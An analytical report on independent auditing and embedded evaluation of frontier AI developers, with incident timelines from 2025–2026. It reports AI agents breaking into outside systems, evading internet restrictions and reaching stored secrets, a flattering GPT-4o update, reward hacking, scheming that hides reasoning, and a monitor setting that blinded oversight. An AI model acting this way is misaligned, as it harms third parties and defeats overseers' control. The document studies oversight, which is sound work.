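Illinois's SB 315 goes further on independence. Large developers must publish a framework and, in the words quoted by Charnock and colleagues, "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, such as publishing a framework that covers the right topics, so a developer could pass with a framework that permits far too much risk. An audit law can also be too narrow in scope to have much effect. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have done little to change employers' behaviour.

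At national level, developers have made voluntary pledges instead. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord signalled that the government would not regulate for now.

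The government can still influence a release informally. In June 2026, OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6. At their request, it first released the model to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The staged release depended on a private conversation, and another developer would have no published rule for when to expect the same request or what evidence would end the restriction.

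A national law could also weaken the state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. He relays a critic's complaint that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a deployment. He also credits the draft with some good provisions.

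### What developers require of themselves

No American law mentioned here sets a pass mark for a model, so the developer's policy usually determines which test results should delay a release.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. A "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. A model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and says its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

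A developer can treat a model as dangerous without proof that it is. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. The choice of standard of proof matters most when tests are weak. For example, if tests have a 60% chance of revealing a dangerous capability in a model that has it, a developer that adds safeguards only when the tests reveal the capability will leave 40% of dangerous models without them. Adding safeguards unless the tests can rule the capability out would cover all the dangerous models, because tests that weak can't rule anything out, but it would also cover many harmless ones.

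Under either standard, the developer can usually still release the model. The question is then how well the safeguards work, and "sufficiently minimize" does not specify a failure rate that an outsider could check.

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it has promised to announce the change publicly and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

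Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses regular tests to warn when a model is getting close to one. In the versions published in 2025, a model that reaches a level needs a safety case, which a governance body within the company must find adequate before general release. The company therefore reviews and judges its own model unless it invites outsiders to take part. The current framework commits it to external evaluations only "as appropriate", a phrase that Charnock and colleagues also find in Anthropic's policy.

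Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version in February 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that the overall risk is at a particular level. A critic quoted by Mowshowitz objects that the new version drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop, whatever others do, if it can't provide enough assurance about the risk. If so, a poor Risk Report may embarrass Anthropic, but the policy doesn't oblige the company to act on it. The same critic says that Anthropic's separate legal compliance framework has no binding provisions on its internal use of models.

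Outsiders do examine some of these reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section on the risks of AI automating research and development in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from this was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They had much more information than the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, but Anthropic had still chosen and written the material they were judging.

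Some safety engineers think developers' safety cases start too late. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that developers mostly use these cases to argue that a finished model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want safety cases to begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system is retired. A language model's developer would then have to explain, for example, why it chose a training method that might make the model's reasoning harder to read.

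OpenAI issued a statement on safety cases for training in September 2026. It now describes its outside assessors' work as complementing those cases, and the assessors focus on training and internal use.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a finished model through the same kind of connection that customers use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. First, some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Second, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Third, models may detect that they are being tested.

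Training can also hide a problem from anyone who sees only the final version of a model. Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, describe how signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear because the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to word it innocently. The developer's own tests may miss the problem too. Anthropic's automated evaluations failed to detect severe misalignment in an experimental model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated cyberattack.

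Embedded assessment is meant to fill these gaps by giving evaluators roughly the same access as the developer's own risk staff, usually in its offices. METR did the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitor ignored all of it. Customers can't see that setting, and testing the model itself, however extensively, would not have revealed the fault.

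In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed that developers make such assessments continuous. If an assessment ends on a fixed date, the evaluators may have to abandon an unexpected finding, and their conclusions go out of date as the developer changes its models and tools. If the developer decides each time whether to hold an assessment, it may invite evaluators only when it expects good news. Unannounced visits would show ordinary practice better, but they are hard to arrange securely. Some other industries already have permanent inspectors: the US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every plant, and the US bank regulator keeps staff at banks with assets above $500 billion.

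The proposal also includes detailed public reports at least every quarter. A named senior employee would have to answer for the company's response, and evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to the board. The scope would include, at a minimum, the monitoring and restriction of internal agents and whether models stay aligned throughout their development.

At the end of September, Apollo Research published its own principles, which centre each assessment on specific claims and require public reporting. This resembles the way a safety case works. A day later, it set out four claims that it thinks every safety case about scheming must make. Apollo is now testing them at OpenAI:

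- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks don't bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would be able to detect it.

An assessor can refute the third claim by finding a single attempt at subversion in the company's logs. The fourth is harder to test, because a list of detected cases won't include reasoning that nobody can recognise as subversive.

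### What developers have agreed to

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" soon afterwards. Anthropic announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that it had begun giving METR that kind of access. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later. The two best-described arrangements differ from each other and from the proposal:

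| | Proposal by Charnock and colleagues | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Contact with staff | Interviews, meetings and internal messages | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Employees approved in advance; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
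| What the developer may withhold | Anything for which it gives a specific reason | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, model architecture | Information it can't technically provide, or that raises security or intellectual-property concerns |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no veto by Anthropic | Two reports |
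| Redactions | Narrow, and evaluators say whether they matter | Narrow, and METR can dispute them publicly | May cover evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain the effect |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI each involve six evaluators. Most of the details about METR's come from *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, and from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarises the limits at OpenAI.

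Anthropic gives METR the best terms it offers evaluators. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in that tier, though Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights later. Readers of a favourable review therefore need to know which tier it came from, because an evaluator in the lowest tier may not have been able to publish an unfavourable one.

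ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of OpenAI's other three assessors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help find problems during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

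### Disputes over access, publication and money

Several researchers thought OpenAI had promised more than it delivered. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

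Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and its voluntary decision to invite them. But he concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge and presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which is less demanding.

Internal messages can reveal whether staff follow the written procedures, but they also contain personal information and business plans unrelated to safety. Charnock and colleagues warn that people may censor themselves or move a conversation elsewhere if they know an evaluator is reading. Employees may be even more guarded in approved interviews because the company has arranged them.

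Publication terms determine how much of the evidence for a conclusion the public sees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms are better than those of an earlier exercise, when METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report but the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

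Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since an evaluator may later work for a competitor. But an outsider may need to know how a company trains a model to judge the model's risk. Narrow redactions seem a fair compromise if the evaluator can challenge them and has the right to say when they remove the evidence for a conclusion.

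Money and the prospect of future work can also affect independence, and developers still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says its evaluators must hold no equity in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company being evaluated. METR's embedded team works separately, so even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks its role looks much like contract work.

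Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing conflicts of interest, rotating evaluators and imposing a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with the developer or its competitors. They acknowledge that few people have the necessary skills. Rotation would also remove evaluators just as they had learned how the company's systems work, and gaining that knowledge is the main advantage of embedding them. An evaluator whose income didn't depend on the developer's goodwill would need these precautions less, but somebody else would have to pay, and neither the accord nor the published agreements provides for that.

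### Who can act on a bad finding?

The agreements mostly cover what evaluators may see and publish. METR's public report on its first assessment at Anthropic described no formal procedure for handling a refusal by the company to fix a fault. Charnock and colleagues propose sending such a dispute to a senior employee, then to the board, and eventually to a government body if neither acts. They expect the last step to be difficult while assessments remain voluntary, because a developer that fears it may decline to take part.

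Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to correct a problem, whereas METR can publish its findings and report any failure by Anthropic to act on them.

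## How quickly have AI developers found and corrected failures?

Continuing tests protect people only if the developer notices a failure and stops it in time. Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dates to show how long this took in several cases. Two cases concern models that the public was using:

| Case | Began | Detected | Contained | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes too flattering and agreeable | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April, by users and OpenAI | About 29 April | 29 April |
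| Researchers bypass a safeguard on Claude Fable 5 | Unknown; the model launched on 9 June 2026 | By 12 June, by Amazon | 12 June | 12 June |

The others happened in training, testing or internal use:

| Case | Began | Detected | Contained | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological-weapons filters don't run on contractors' chats | May 2025 | Unknown | April 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
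| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gains unauthorised access to outside systems | January 2026 | August, by Anthropic | Unknown | September |
| Three other Claude models do the same | April 2026 for the earliest | 23–24 July, by Anthropic | 23 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents access an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI learned of it in August; who found it is unknown | Unknown | 10 September, to the Australian government |
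| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July, by Hugging Face; 19–20 July, by OpenAI | About 13 July, by Hugging Face; 20 July, by OpenAI | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions in a UK government test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August 2026 |
| An OpenAI agent gets past internet restrictions during training | 20 September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September |

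Most of these dates come from the companies themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the missing filters. The Press Trust of India reported the September case.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the updated model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans (VentureBeat, 2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

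OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users and that no test before release measured sycophancy. The new version did well on general tests of behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

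The trial was badly suited to finding this problem. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI used the same kind of ratings to judge the trial. If people rate flattery highly, the training produces more of it and the trial results look better. Recruiting more users would only have made the misleading result more precise. OpenAI also thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. Developers therefore need to test the whole update even after showing that each part is harmless.

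OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act quickly because it still had the old version and ran every copy itself.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, promised to announce even small updates, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. The most important change was probably to let behaviour problems block a launch on testers' judgement alone, even when the measurements look good. People had noticed the problem before release, but nothing in the old process obliged OpenAI to wait.

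### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking abilities when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the attack itself. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts that contact on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

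OpenAI reports that an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, about 46 days before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an evaluation but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and they shut it down. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and the break-in began three days later.

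The monitoring software worked better in this case than the process around it. The repairs of 5 and 6 July illustrate why a developer shouldn't rely on a patch until people have tested it.

The alert that finally led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, agents gained access to 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. Responders began cutting off the agents early the next day, about 12 hours after the alert.

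OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff had followed that rule on 19 July, they would have stopped the agents from reaching the secrets. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company expanded that monitoring after learning what the attack looked like, so the claim is only weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different failure.

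OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). All three warnings came earlier, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why its staff didn't act on them.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of the company's records of 141,006 test runs, which began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day the review began, identified three incidents the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it could reach had noticed anything.

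In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public software registry. The registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 outside systems. Anthropic learned of the incident only through the July review.

That review missed some runs. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents again, but no others as serious. Four known incidents are a very small test of recall, so at 95% confidence the search could still miss about half of all incidents like these. It may do worse on kinds nobody has thought to look for.

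Anthropic also revised its first explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it said it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Further tests suggested that the models had discounted strong evidence that the outside systems were real. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

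Until then, Anthropic had checked most evaluations by running automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It now uses monitors that can block an action before it happens. In Anthropic's tests, these reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. A new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as having no real consequences.

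OpenAI agents accessed the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company told the government 84 days later.

### Suspensions, pauses and a cancelled release

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to it and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities.

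Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order gave no specific details of the concern and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It argued that applying the order's standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It then trained a filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

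Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, so it is hard to say whether the suspension was justified. The suspension did limit exposure quickly, but the company and the government had not agreed on conditions for withdrawing the model, and they disagreed about whether the bypass was serious. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate bypasses by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily people can turn them into an attack, and how easily people can find them. Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe bypasses, which is a weaker commitment than withdrawing the model.

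Nolan (2026) reported that both companies also paused some training after the summer's incidents. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, where models learn from rewards for completing tasks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

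OpenAI paused again in September, after the training incident on the 20th. It stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only once OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards in place. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

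Because OpenAI shelved the model, the public never used it, though people inside the company had already used it in tests. Anthropic had similarly corrected a model during development in February, when it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. But some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, much as OpenAI's staff underestimated the alert of 27 June.

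### Detection took longer than containment

The dates give these delays, with ranges where only the month is known:

| Case | From start to detection by the developer | From detection to containment | From detection to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Hugging Face | 8 days | About 12 hours | 2 days |
| Three Claude incidents | About 3 months for the earliest | Same day | 7 days |
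| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | Unknown | 10 to 40 days |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 to 8 months | Unknown | Less than 6 weeks |

The template safety argument that Barrett and colleagues examined in 2025 allowed one day for detection and a week for the whole response. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o within a week, but took three days to recognise the problem. In the other cases, detection alone took more than a week.

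Wherever both dates are known, developers contained the failure within two days of recognising it. They can therefore reasonably argue that they will stop a hosted model quickly once they recognise a serious failure, but they have a much weaker case for assuming that they will recognise it quickly. At 100 ruined records a day, the record-keeping assistant would ruin 500 records if the failure went unrecognised for five days and about 9,000 if it went unrecognised for three months.

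Reporting deadlines don't shorten the delay before a provider notices a failure. Under the EU's 15-day limit, for example, a provider that takes eight months to notice a serious incident can still report it on time.

Most of the long delays come from tests in which the developers had deliberately switched off safeguards, so the comparison is less favorable to them than one based on ordinary deployment would be. OpenAI says the automatic review in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nobody outside the company can check such a claim without the logs (Casar (2026)).

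### Two readings of the record

A favourable reading of the evidence is that developers can correct failures. OpenAI withdrew a bad update within days, and both companies changed their monitoring after the 2026 incidents. One company's disclosure also led another to find failures of its own. According to Axios, Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during tests. Newer models may also behave better. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The companies have since agreed to host embedded evaluators, who may notice problems that staff overlook.

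On an unfavourable reading, developers detected failures too late and depended on outsiders to find them. Users complained about GPT-4o, Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass, and Hugging Face discovered its own break-in. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply to him suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

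Up to July 2026, the dates fit the unfavourable reading better. OpenAI had internal warnings for six weeks and didn't stop the tests that led to the break-in, while Anthropic wasn't monitoring most of its evaluations closely enough to get a warning. Developers also can't rely on outsiders to alert them, since two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing.

It is too early to say whether the new monitoring has solved the problem. OpenAI disclosed the September training incident within five days, much faster than in most earlier cases. But in the autumn of 2026, people could know only about the September failures they had found quickly. A failure that takes eight months to detect would not appear in the record until the following May. The drop in the simulated rate from 80% to 30% is progress, but a model that does something severely harmful in 30% of runs still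 needs people or other software to stop it.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

The disclosed cases provide no reliable count of failures, or of the occasions on which one could have happened.

Anthropic's incident rate depends heavily on the second count. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. All four incidents involved seven runs, and dividing these by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower, mainly because the wider search included much activity in which a model had little opportunity to attack anyone. Neither rate predicts how often Claude would do this for a customer, because Claude was instructed to break into systems in the tests, which ran without the usual safeguards.

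Ranking developers by their number of incidents would be a mistake, because the count depends on how hard a company looks for failures and what it chooses to disclose. It is also unclear what should count as one incident. Four runs against the same organisation count as one at Anthropic, and three days of activity by many agents count as one at OpenAI.

Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environments, and says the company didn't answer. To estimate the failure rate, we would also need to know how many runs Anthropic had monitored and what share of real failures its monitors catch.
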